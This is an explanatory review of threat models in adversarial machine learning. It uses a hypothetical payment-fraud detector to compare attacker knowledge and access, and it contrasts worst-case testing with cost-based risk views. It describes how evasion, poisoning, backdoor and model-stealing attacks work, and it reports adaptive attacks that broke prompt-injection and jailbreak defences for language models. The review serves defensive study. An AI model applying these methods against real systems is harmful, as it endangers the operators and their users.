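# Realistic threat models across the machine-learning lifecycle

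## The machine-learning lifecycle and what an attacker needs at each stage

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date attacks on the inputs of spam filters to 2004. They date the first attack that corrupted training data to 2006; its target was software that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. The field then grew very fast, and Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

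A typical paper in this literature shows that an attack succeeds if the attacker has certain information and abilities. Whether a real attacker has them depends on how an organisation collects its data, who can open its files and what its product shows to strangers. A threat model is a description of what a given attacker knows, can change and wants. The same machine-learning model can face attackers as different as a dismissed engineer who kept a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers) and a stranger on the internet who has only a web form.

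Much of the shared vocabulary comes from two American institutions. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes a taxonomy of attacks, sorted by the type of AI system, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest final edition is by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft successor dated 9 November. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers, and is open for public comment until 18 December. The 2025 definitions stand until NIST finishes the new edition.

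MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies, whereas the NIST taxonomy mainly defines terms. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, bases ATLAS on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it (MITRE, 2023). It assigns each technique a level of evidence. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and lets users filter it by level of evidence.

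### From raw data to retraining

Practitioners call the routine of building and running models MLOps (machine learning operations). *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a cycle in which an organisation decides what it needs, collects data, sets up computers and permissions, develops a model, deploys it and monitors it, then uses the monitoring results in the next round. Vassilev and colleagues use only two stages, training and deployment. That is enough for classifying attacks, but it leaves out the handovers where one person's work becomes another's input and access often changes.

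Suppose a company processes card payments for online shops and trains a model to detect fraudulent payments. Five groups interact with its system. An anonymous user is anyone who enters a card number on a checkout page. The customers are the shops, which hold accounts. Cardholders and banks contribute data when they report a payment as fraudulent. Suppliers sell the company device records, software and computing. Employees do the remaining work on the system. A real company might divide access differently.

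The raw data are records of past payments, each giving the amount, time, shop, device and delivery address. Each record needs a label, fraud or legitimate, and most labels come from disputes. A payment counts as fraud if the cardholder disputes it and as legitimate if nobody has disputed it after sixty days. Analysts decide the unclear cases. Outsiders cannot open this database, but many can write to it. A shopper adds a row with every purchase, a cardholder sets a label with every dispute, and the supplier of the device records can change one column in millions of rows at once. The company's data engineers can read and alter nearly everything, within the permissions that its administrators have set.

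In development, data scientists write code that turns a raw payment into features, such as the number of payments from the same device in the past hour, and then train a model on those features. This stage involves the company's own code, the open-source libraries it depends on, a frozen copy of the data and, at the end, the weights. The data scientists can read all of these and change everything except the libraries' published source. A library's maintainers can't read any of the company's material, but they can change code that the company's own code calls. Patel and colleagues' lifecycle includes version control, which records changes to data, features and code and lets the team return to an earlier model. An employee who tampers with the training code should therefore leave a trace.

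The finished weights go into a registry, a store of model versions from which the live service loads the current one. Patel and colleagues place automated tests and a manual review before release. In the imaginary company, three engineers can write to the registry and about thirty people can read from it. An attacker needs only read access to steal the model.

Once the model is in service, outsiders can reach it in two ways. A shop sends each payment to a programming interface and gets back a decision and a risk score between 0 and 100. A shopper sees only whether the payment went through. MITRE's ATLAS lists these separately, as *AI Model Inference API Access* for people who query a model through its own interface and *AI-Enabled Product or Service* for people who reach it through a product. A shopper whose payment fails cannot be sure the model was responsible, since fixed rules and human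 analysts also stop payments. The production system consists of the deployed model together with these rules, analysts, preprocessing and monitoring.

The service logs every payment, score and decision, and employees watch the logs for odd shifts. On the first of each month, a program takes a year of logged payments, attaches the labels and trains a new model. This retraining both hinders and helps an attacker. Weights copied in March describe a model that the company retires in April, although its successor will probably resemble it. But if a fraudster gets a payment through in March and nobody disputes it, that payment is in the training data by June with the label "legitimate". Someone who could only send inputs to the running model can therefore, after a delay, alter a tiny part of the training data.

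### Knowing, changing and wanting

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker by knowledge, capability and goal. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about or has access to: the training data, the data that pass through the running system, and the weights. Capability is what the attacker can alter, whether training inputs, their labels or the inputs at run time. The paper also counts the ability to observe the model's outputs as a capability, which fits this definition a little awkwardly because observing alters nothing.

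Attackers cannot be ranked on a single scale of access, because some can change parts of a system that they cannot read. The shopper, for example, can change the fraud detector's training data but cannot read any of it. An outside auditor with a read-only copy of the weights and the feature code can change nothing, but can calculate on their own computer which payments would pass, without sending the company a single one. Read-only permission is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to data, code or parameters may be crucial to a strong attack even when the attacker can modify none of them.

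Their taxonomy also divides capability more finely. An attacker may control part of the training data (as the shopper does), the model's parameters (an engineer who can write to the registry), the inputs at run time (the shopper again) or the source code (a library's maintainer). An attacker may have only query access, as a shop does, and so be able only to send inputs and receive predictions. Vassilev and colleagues add a restriction called label limit, under which attackers cannot choose the labels of the samples they insert and must use a "clean-label" attack. This restriction matters a good deal for the fraud detector, because a thief who pays with a stolen card does not decide whether its owner complains, and so cannot choose the payment's label.

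The goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability makes the system useless, for instance by making the detector decline so many legitimate payments that the company switches it off, or take so long over each payment that checkouts time out. An attack on integrity gets particular payments through without changing the detector's overall accuracy. An attack on confidentiality extracts a secret, which may be the model itself or a fact about the people in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify both as privacy attacks. A card thief has good reason to attack integrity but little reason to attack availability, since a detector that visibly fails draws engineers' attention.

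### White-box, grey-box and black-box

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and training settings, and, in the broadest reading, its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between. For example, a grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

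Three labels are too few, because "black-box" covers both the shop, which sees the model's score, and the shopper, who sees only whether the payment is accepted. If the shop lowers a payment by ten euros and the score falls from 83 to 79, it has learnt that a smaller amount lowers the score. A shopper who makes the same change and is refused both times has learnt almost nothing. Vassilev and colleagues therefore separate score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, from decision-based attacks, which are more restricted because they use only its final label.

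An attack also depends on the query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can send before cost, limits or detection stop them. A shop with a test account might send thousands of payments a day, whereas a thief may use up a stolen card after a handful of refusals. An attacker may also need to know how the company processes inputs before they reach the model. Someone who has the weights but doesn't know over what period the company counts "payments from the same device" can't tell which features a given payment will have. Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge of the features among the common grey-box assumptions and name finance as a field where it is important. Grosse and colleagues make a similar observation about malware detection, where the secret encoding of features limits the attacker.

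The label that fits an attacker may also change during an attack. Access in MITRE's *AI Model Access* ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data originate, and an attacker may use several levels in one attack. For example, a fraudster could register as a shop, use the scores to develop a method, and then use it at another shop's checkout. A useful description of an ordinary card thief needs more detail than any label gives. The thief sees only whether a payment is accepted or refused, has perhaps five attempts per card, does not know the model's features, and has a rough idea of what normal payments look like.

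### The attacks and their requirements

Evasion means changing an input at run time so that the model produces the output the attacker wants. In the classic formulation, the attacker starts with an input x, here a payment that the detector F would decline, and looks for the smallest change δ for which F(x + δ) = "legitimate". An attacker who has a neural network's weights can search for δ by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the output changes fastest. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate that direction from the model's outputs, or train or download a substitute model. Using an evasion built on a substitute against the real target is called a transfer attack. Unlike the photographs on which researchers often test these methods, x + δ must still work as a payment, so the card has to work and the goods must arrive where the thief can collect them. A condition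 that the real object must still meet after the change is called a problem-space constraint.

Poisoning means changing training data or labels so that the trained model behaves worse, or behaves as the attacker wants. In its simplest form the attacker flips labels, from "fraud" to "legitimate" or the reverse. The elaborate form goes by the name bilevel, because it nests one optimisation inside another. Write D for the company's own data, P for the poisoned samples, V for the cases on which the attacker wants errors, and L for the loss, a measure of error. The attacker then solves

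maximise L(V, θ\*) over P, where θ\* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

The inner line is the company's training run, which produces weights θ\* from D and P together. The outer line is the attacker's choice of P in anticipation of that run. Because θ\* depends on both D and P, the attacker needs D, or something like it, to predict how P will affect training.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A detector with a backdoor can pass its tests and work normally for months, yet fail to flag any payment that combines, say, a particular odd amount with a particular delivery note.

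Model stealing means copying a model's function or parameters from its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this model extraction, but Grosse and colleagues use that term only for deducing how someone built a model. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. In one method, the attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on known records and uses them to learn how a model's output differs between records inside and outside its training set. With the fraud detector, a shop that holds a person's payment record might use this method to discover that the person's payment to another shop was in the training data.

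In NIST's terminology, attribute inference means working out a sensitive attribute of a training record, such as a cardholder's nationality. Property inference means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of payments that were fraudulent. Grosse and colleagues use both names for a single attack, in which the attacker feeds a model's weights to a second classifier. The last row of the table below covers that attack.

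Prompt injection means planting text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It does not work against a detector of this kind, but it would become possible if the company used a language model to summarise disputes for its analysts, because cardholders write the disputes.

The table describes in words the requirements that Grosse and colleagues compiled from the research literature. "Run-time data" means the deployed model's inputs and the corresponding outputs. The last column applies the requirements to the imaginary company.

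| Attack | Must know | Must be able to change | Must see the model's answers | Goal | Who could qualify at the payments company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, bilevel | Training data; sometimes the weights | Training inputs; sometimes their labels | No | Availability | A data engineer |
| Poisoning, label flip | Training data; sometimes the weights | Training labels | No | Availability | A fraud analyst |
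| Backdoor | Training data and run-time data; sometimes the weights | Training inputs and run-time inputs; sometimes training labels | No | Integrity | A data engineer who also makes payments |
| Evasion, white-box | Run-time data and the weights | Run-time inputs | No | Integrity | A fraudster with a leaked copy of the model |
| Evasion, black-box | Run-time data | Run-time inputs | Sometimes | Integrity | A shopper or a shop |
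| Model stealing | Sometimes run-time data | Sometimes run-time inputs | Yes | Confidentiality | A shop that receives scores |
| Membership inference | Run-time data, including the record in question | Sometimes run-time inputs | Yes | Confidentiality | A shop that holds the record |
| Attribute inference | The weights | Nothing | No | Confidentiality | Anyone who can read the registry |

The shopper adds to the training data every day but is missing from the poisoning rows, because poisoning as researchers usually study it also requires knowledge of those data. Grosse and colleagues note, however, that rough knowledge may be enough, since someone attacking an image classifier sometimes needs only images of the same kind, not the exact ones used in training. Payment records leaked from another processor might serve the same purpose here. The fraud analyst doesn't need leaked records, because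 an analyst can already see the data and change the labels.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and run-time data. In a company that trains once, on records from its own archive, few people would control both. Monthly retraining gives the shopper control of both, since they could make small, undisputed purchases with the trigger in spring and use the trigger with stolen cards in autumn. The table does not show how many such purchases they would need to make among millions of honest ones.

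It also assumes that an attacker plants a backdoor through the data. Grosse and colleagues note elsewhere that an attacker can supply a ready-made model that already contains one, and Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker can insert one by controlling the source code, particularly when a company outsources its training. Someone who supplies the model or the code would not need access to the company's payment records. Similarly, an attacker who can read the detector's weights in the registry can copy it without having to reconstruct it from its answers.

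The entries in the table are close to yes-or-no, but access in a working company comes in degrees. To account for this, Grosse and colleagues asked the 271 practitioners in their survey separately about access for people inside a company, including its clients, and for third parties, meaning anyone at all. For third parties, the most common arrangements were queries with visible answers or no access. Even that division would put the shop and the data engineer in one group, although the shop sees a score and the engineer can rewrite the training set.

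## The view that defenders should assume an attacker who knows everything

According to an older tradition in security, designers should build a system that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it, rather than rely on estimates of what each person is likely to learn. If the payments company's detector met this standard, it would matter little what any outsider or employee had learned about it.

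This assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. Under the second, a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and its capture by the enemy must cause no trouble. Only the key, a short setting that the correspondents can memorise and change at will, has to stay secret. The main reason for this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a key is easier to replace than a machine. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but an army that relies on the secrecy of a machine has to redesign and replace every machine once the enemy gets hold of one. Designers who follow the principle assume that the enemy has a copy of the design, though they don't have to publish it.

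In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption, while acknowledging that a codebreaker often does not know which system the other side is using. He argued that this ignorance protects a message less than it seems to. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key. If the three types have similar numbers of keys, this only triples the possibilities, and a simple substitution cipher already has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since any designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

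### From ciphers to models

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against evasion. In their view, a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defence algorithm secret, even from an attacker with only black-box access to the model.

Attackers can get hold of a model in several ways. Anyone who can read the payments company's registry could copy the weights. If a company installs its model on customers' computers, anyone can get at it by taking the software apart, as researchers did in 2019 to get past the malware detector of the security firm Cylance. Some owners publish their models, as Google did with the one that identifies file types in Gmail. In each case, a defence that worked only because attackers didn't know the model stops working, perhaps without the defender noticing.

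Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, provided they resemble a cryptographic key. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input qualify. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

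By this test, a model's weights make a poor key. The payments company replaces them only once a month, probably with similar ones, and every score a shop receives reveals a little about the weights.

### The worst case as a bound

The assumption of full knowledge has a mathematical counterpart. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss of a model F as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(F(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ].

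Here x is an input with correct label y, L is the loss, and D measures how far the altered input x′ is from x. The attacker may change the input by at most ε. For each input, the attacker picks the permitted x′ with the highest loss, and E averages these losses over the data. The expression has no term for what the attacker knows.

The maximum loss over all permitted inputs x′ is therefore an upper bound for every attacker limited to the same changes. An attacker who has never seen the weights may work from a substitute model or simply guess, but whatever they submit is one of the permitted x′, so the loss it causes cannot exceed the maximum. This holds for every input, and so for the average. Because an optimal white-box attacker reaches the maximum, a model that withstands that attacker also withstands black-box attackers limited to the same changes. A model that withstands black-box attacks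 may still fail against a white-box one.

The argument holds only if the permitted changes and the model are the same. A calculation that varies only the payment amount gives no protection against a shopper who also changes the delivery address, and an attacker who has poisoned the training data faces a different model.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers can rarely compute the maximum. Each colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. If the attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a single image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with about 3,800 digits. Testing a random sample of them would probably miss a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion times. Researchers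 therefore search for a bad input, usually with no guarantee that the one they find is the worst.

The worst-case loss is an upper limit on both the loss that a tester's search finds and the loss that a real attacker causes, but either of these two losses can be larger than the other. If the tester searched badly, an attacker who knows less than the tester may still do more damage than the search found.

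*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined a defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights. When they instead transferred attacked images from a different model, accuracy fell to 67%. An optimal white-box attack would have lowered accuracy at least as much. The encoding had deprived the white-box attack of a usable gradient without removing the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues built a white-box attack that worked around this and reduced accuracy to 30%. Training on attacked images without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less accurate under attack.

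### Attacks designed for the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after studying the finished defence. Carlini and colleagues think that testing a defence without an adaptive attack is of very limited use, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

Tests of published defences support this view. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obstructing the gradient. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set. The team did not refute the claims for the other two, which train the model on attacked images.

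Researchers learnt from this, though not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and bypassed every one with known tools. A common fault in the original tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. All but one of the teams that designed the defences replied to Tramèr and colleagues, and all that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

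Weak testing of defences returned with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers also recruited human attackers through a competition with over 500 participants. Together, these attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, even with limited information about the target, though a single attacker might have done worse.

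One of the twelve, MELON, is relevant to Kerckhoffs's principle because it relies on a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. An attack without knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped the defender somewhat, but most attacks succeeded either way.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and said explicitly that they were testing whether a defence holds, regardless of how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence provides no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues likewise object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. They want any threat model to let the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the model.

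### What secrecy is worth

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much a company gains by keeping secret whether it has defended its image classifier against evasion. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet. The attacker built each attack on either a defended or an undefended substitute model. On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended.

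They then treated the choice as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The table gives the average share of ImageNet images that the target misclassified under VNI-FGSM, one of the nine attacks.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If a company announces that it always defends its model, the attacker will use a defended substitute, and the error rate will be 36.41%. Defended models misclassify 28.34% of these pictures even when nobody attacks. If the company announces nothing and randomly uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker can no longer match the target reliably, and the expected error falls slightly to 36.07%.

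Openness therefore helps the attacker by 0.34 percentage points in this case. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, openness made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that revealing even this one fact can harm security, which is true, but the harm is very small. Secrecy also helps only if the company sometimes uses a model it knows to be weaker, and most companies would be reluctant to explain that to their customers.

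The result probably does not count against Kerckhoffs's principle. In the calculation, the attacker can know the figure of 21.53% and still gain nothing from it. Like a key, the outcome of the random draw has to stay secret, but the company can replace it at any time by drawing again.

Attackers who are actually mistaken about whether the target is defended lose far more. On CIFAR-10, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate of defended models by 3.40 percentage points with an undefended substitute and by 17.19 with a defended one. The defender benefits from this difference only while the attacker keeps using an undefended substitute.

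### An upper bound is not a forecast

The main objection to planning for an all-knowing attacker is that the worst case shows how much damage is possible but not how much is likely. If the payments company learns that every stolen-card payment could be changed to get past its detector, it still does not know whether thieves will find those changes. Although Fenaux and colleagues study attacks, they call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies usually guard their models' parameters closely.

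In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) support the objection with their experience of trying to break deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They had full access to the systems. Even attackers who knew every software component and the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt. The worst-case expression leaves out failed attempts because it assumes the attacker has the best input from the start. A real system can stop answering after several suspicious inputs, as Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

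They also argue that the usual set of permitted changes is wrong, because most relevant attackers cannot make tiny adjustments to the pixels a model receives, and nothing forces them to keep their changes tiny. If so, the bound overstates what attackers who cannot touch the pixels can do, and it does not apply to those who replace the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited", but think that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That is plausible for a model on its own, but much less clear for a system that gives the attacker no way to deliver the changes.

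Proponents of the worst-case view reply that the alternative is to forecast what attackers will not know or cannot do, and that such forecasts have a poor record. Athalye and colleagues give two examples. Guo and colleagues had proposed a defence that randomly alters images before classifying them, and considered it particularly crucial that the attacker not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero knowing only how the system made those choices, not the choices themselves. Xie and colleagues had designed another randomised defence and dismissed a stronger attack on it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

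Researchers can unintentionally assume an ignorant attacker. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks had used only undefended substitute models, and so understated the harm to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. Evtimov and colleagues accept this part of the argument, noting that attackers who knew the defence have repeatedly beaten models that scored well on fixed tests.

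All these forecasts failed against researchers, who had time, computing power and a professional interest in winning. The failures are good evidence that a defence shouldn't rely solely on attackers' ignorance, but weak evidence about how much effort a card thief will make. Worst-case testing can't fill this gap, because so few models pass. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, the best on CIFAR-10 still left the model wrong on more than half of the attacked images. A company whose detector does as badly learns that a well-informed attacker could beat it, but not whether to worry first about its engineers, the shops or the shoppers.

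## The view that attackers should be judged by access and cost

A company deciding which attackers to worry about first must estimate what each one can reach, what an attack would cost them and what they would gain. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) defend this approach in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team comes from two universities and three companies, including Meta and the antivirus maker Norton. They assume that any attacker with enough resources will eventually succeed, so the purpose of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A defence therefore makes sense only if it costs less than the damage it prevents.

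They quote a Twitter exchange from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, explained why attacks that compute changes to malicious files to evade detection were not a priority for the company. He said that many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors. He also thought that computing the change took much less effort than building a tool that produces many different files with no common feature for Sophos to recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a researcher who helped to found the field, replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to beat a whole antivirus product and had only wanted to show that some models were much less secure than others.

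### Evidence from systems in use

A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence. The first checks for automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third checks for behaviour that ordinary users don't show. Only the fourth examines a post's content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack, such as a nudity detector. A spammer whose post fails does not learn which layer stopped it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. A spammer who imitated an ordinary user and posted rarely would be harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to bother, because a single spam post earns very little.

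The team also examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords. A security firm gave them access to the logs of its commercial detector, which compares logos and page images with those of well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the model. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the image on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

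Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, since only the attackers know how they made a page. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page designed with good knowledge of the model might have been classified as harmless with high confidence and never reached an analyst. The logs therefore show that crude methods are common and sometimes work, but they are poor evidence of how often sophisticated ones succeed.

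The 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) gave the team data on what an attack costs. Contestants had to modify the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors rated each page's probability of being phishing below 0.1. They could see these probabilities but nothing else about the detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers chose web pages because they are easier to modify than malicious programs, which allowed more people to take part.

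Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages. The winners needed 320 queries, and the others needed 343, 608 and 9,982. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, and by that measure the winners were the most efficient. But the contestant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42, the last day. The winners therefore took 84 person-days, seven times the solo contestant's 12 (the paper gives a factor of eight). These are calendar days, though, and nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked.

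The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, wrote on Securelist that they first considered copying the model through queries. They said they dropped this plan when they saw that the leader had needed only 343 queries, and relied instead on expertise and "pure chance". Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this chronology because the winners submitted nine successful pages only seven hours after the leader reached that score. In any case, the public leaderboard encouraged contestants to save queries, even if this took more of their own time. A phisher facing a detector without a query limit has no reason to do so, and might prefer the fourth team's method, which used 9,982 automated queries and probably took little human work.

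Contestants also won the malware track of the 2020 competition through expertise. The best defence was designed for attackers who would adapt their files to its answers, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all their samples past every detector, including this one, by embedding the malware in another program.

### What research on attacks leaves out

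Apruzzese and colleagues then checked whether researchers study such attackers. They reviewed the 1,549 papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, and 63% ran their experiments on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% tested a real system. More than a quarter did not mention costs. In a talk on the paper, they added that only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars and that none counted people's time.

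The papers also used the standard labels inconsistently. An attacker who knows everything about a model except its training data is "white-box" for Shan and colleagues but "grey-box" for Hui and colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop these labels and have researchers state, for each component of a system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read the component or write to it. A shop that uses the fraud detector, for example, would have zero knowledge of the feature code, read access to its own scores and write access to the payments it submits.

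They also want every threat model to include costs. The defender compares what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost to get a rough likelihood. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, and the defender decides whether it justifies the price of a defence. The calculation should include working time, and the history of changes to an attack's code is an imperfect way to estimate it. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss need separate estimates. If a hospital refuses to pay a ransom, the attacker earns nothing, but the hospital still has to rebuild its computers. They recommend that companies give academics more access to real systems and that researchers publish their code without having to fear blame for mistakes.

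Attackers who choose the easiest method have little reason to hide their changes from people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that attackers need not keep changes imperceptible. Apruzzese and colleagues give malware as an example, since no person inspects the file before the model classifies it. The attacker can change the file as much as they like, provided the program still works.

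Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and consider it appropriate to test against attackers with perfect knowledge. But they complain that reviewers may reject a defence against a common, poorly informed attacker because it would fail against a rare, well-informed one.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) express the cost argument as a formula in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. A robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily fool, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues estimate that training it can also take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. The question is when preventing attacks justifies the lower accuracy and extra computation.

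Let A be the accuracy of the standard model and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Let p be the share of all inputs that are attacks, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of a successful attack. Every attack on the standard model succeeds, by assumption, while attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors. The average cost per input is then

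standard model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The two models cost the same when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its additional ordinary errors. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

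If both kinds of error cost the same, the most accuracy a robust model can lose is z = Ap, where A is the standard model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For a standard model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

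However, they acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money or be ordered to by a court, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach. The table applies the general formula to a standard model with 95% accuracy and gives the largest acceptable loss in percentage points.

| Share of inputs that are attacks (p) | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
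|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

The last figure would justify a robust model with 47% accuracy, which no payments company could use. Shops would leave long before their customers had that many payments wrongly refused, so the formula's constant cost for an ordinary error would no longer apply. The smaller figures are more informative. A company that underestimates either p or the cost of an attack by a factor of ten will set its limit about ten times too low.

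The extra cost of training, D, raises the bar further. If the company makes N predictions before it next trains the model, robustness pays when

N[cₐp(A − z) − cₙ(1 − p)z] > D.

Raff and colleagues' equation for this case subtracts the losses that attacks cause the robust model, but it should add them. This is probably a misprint, because their result for equal costs, cₙ = D/(Ap − z), where D is the extra cost per prediction, follows only if those losses are added.

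Suppose the payments company scores a million payments a month, an error costs €20 and a robust model would be 0.5 points less accurate. If accuracy is 95%, 1% of payments are attacks and a successful attack also costs €20, the robust model saves €90,000 a month. If ordinary training costs €1,000 and robust training costs €100,000, the extra €99,000 exceeds that saving. But if a successful attack costs €200, the saving rises to about €1.8 million, far more than the extra cost of training.

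The formula overstates the benefit of robust models, which still fail against many attacks in practice, as tests by Athalye and colleagues showed. If half of all attacks still succeed, the acceptable loss falls from 0.95 points to about 0.5, assuming equal costs and a 1% attack rate.

### Which attacks an average company should expect

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to nine combinations of attack and access. They use "inversion" for both extracting training data and stealing the model. The table gives their verdicts, with their estimate of p in brackets.

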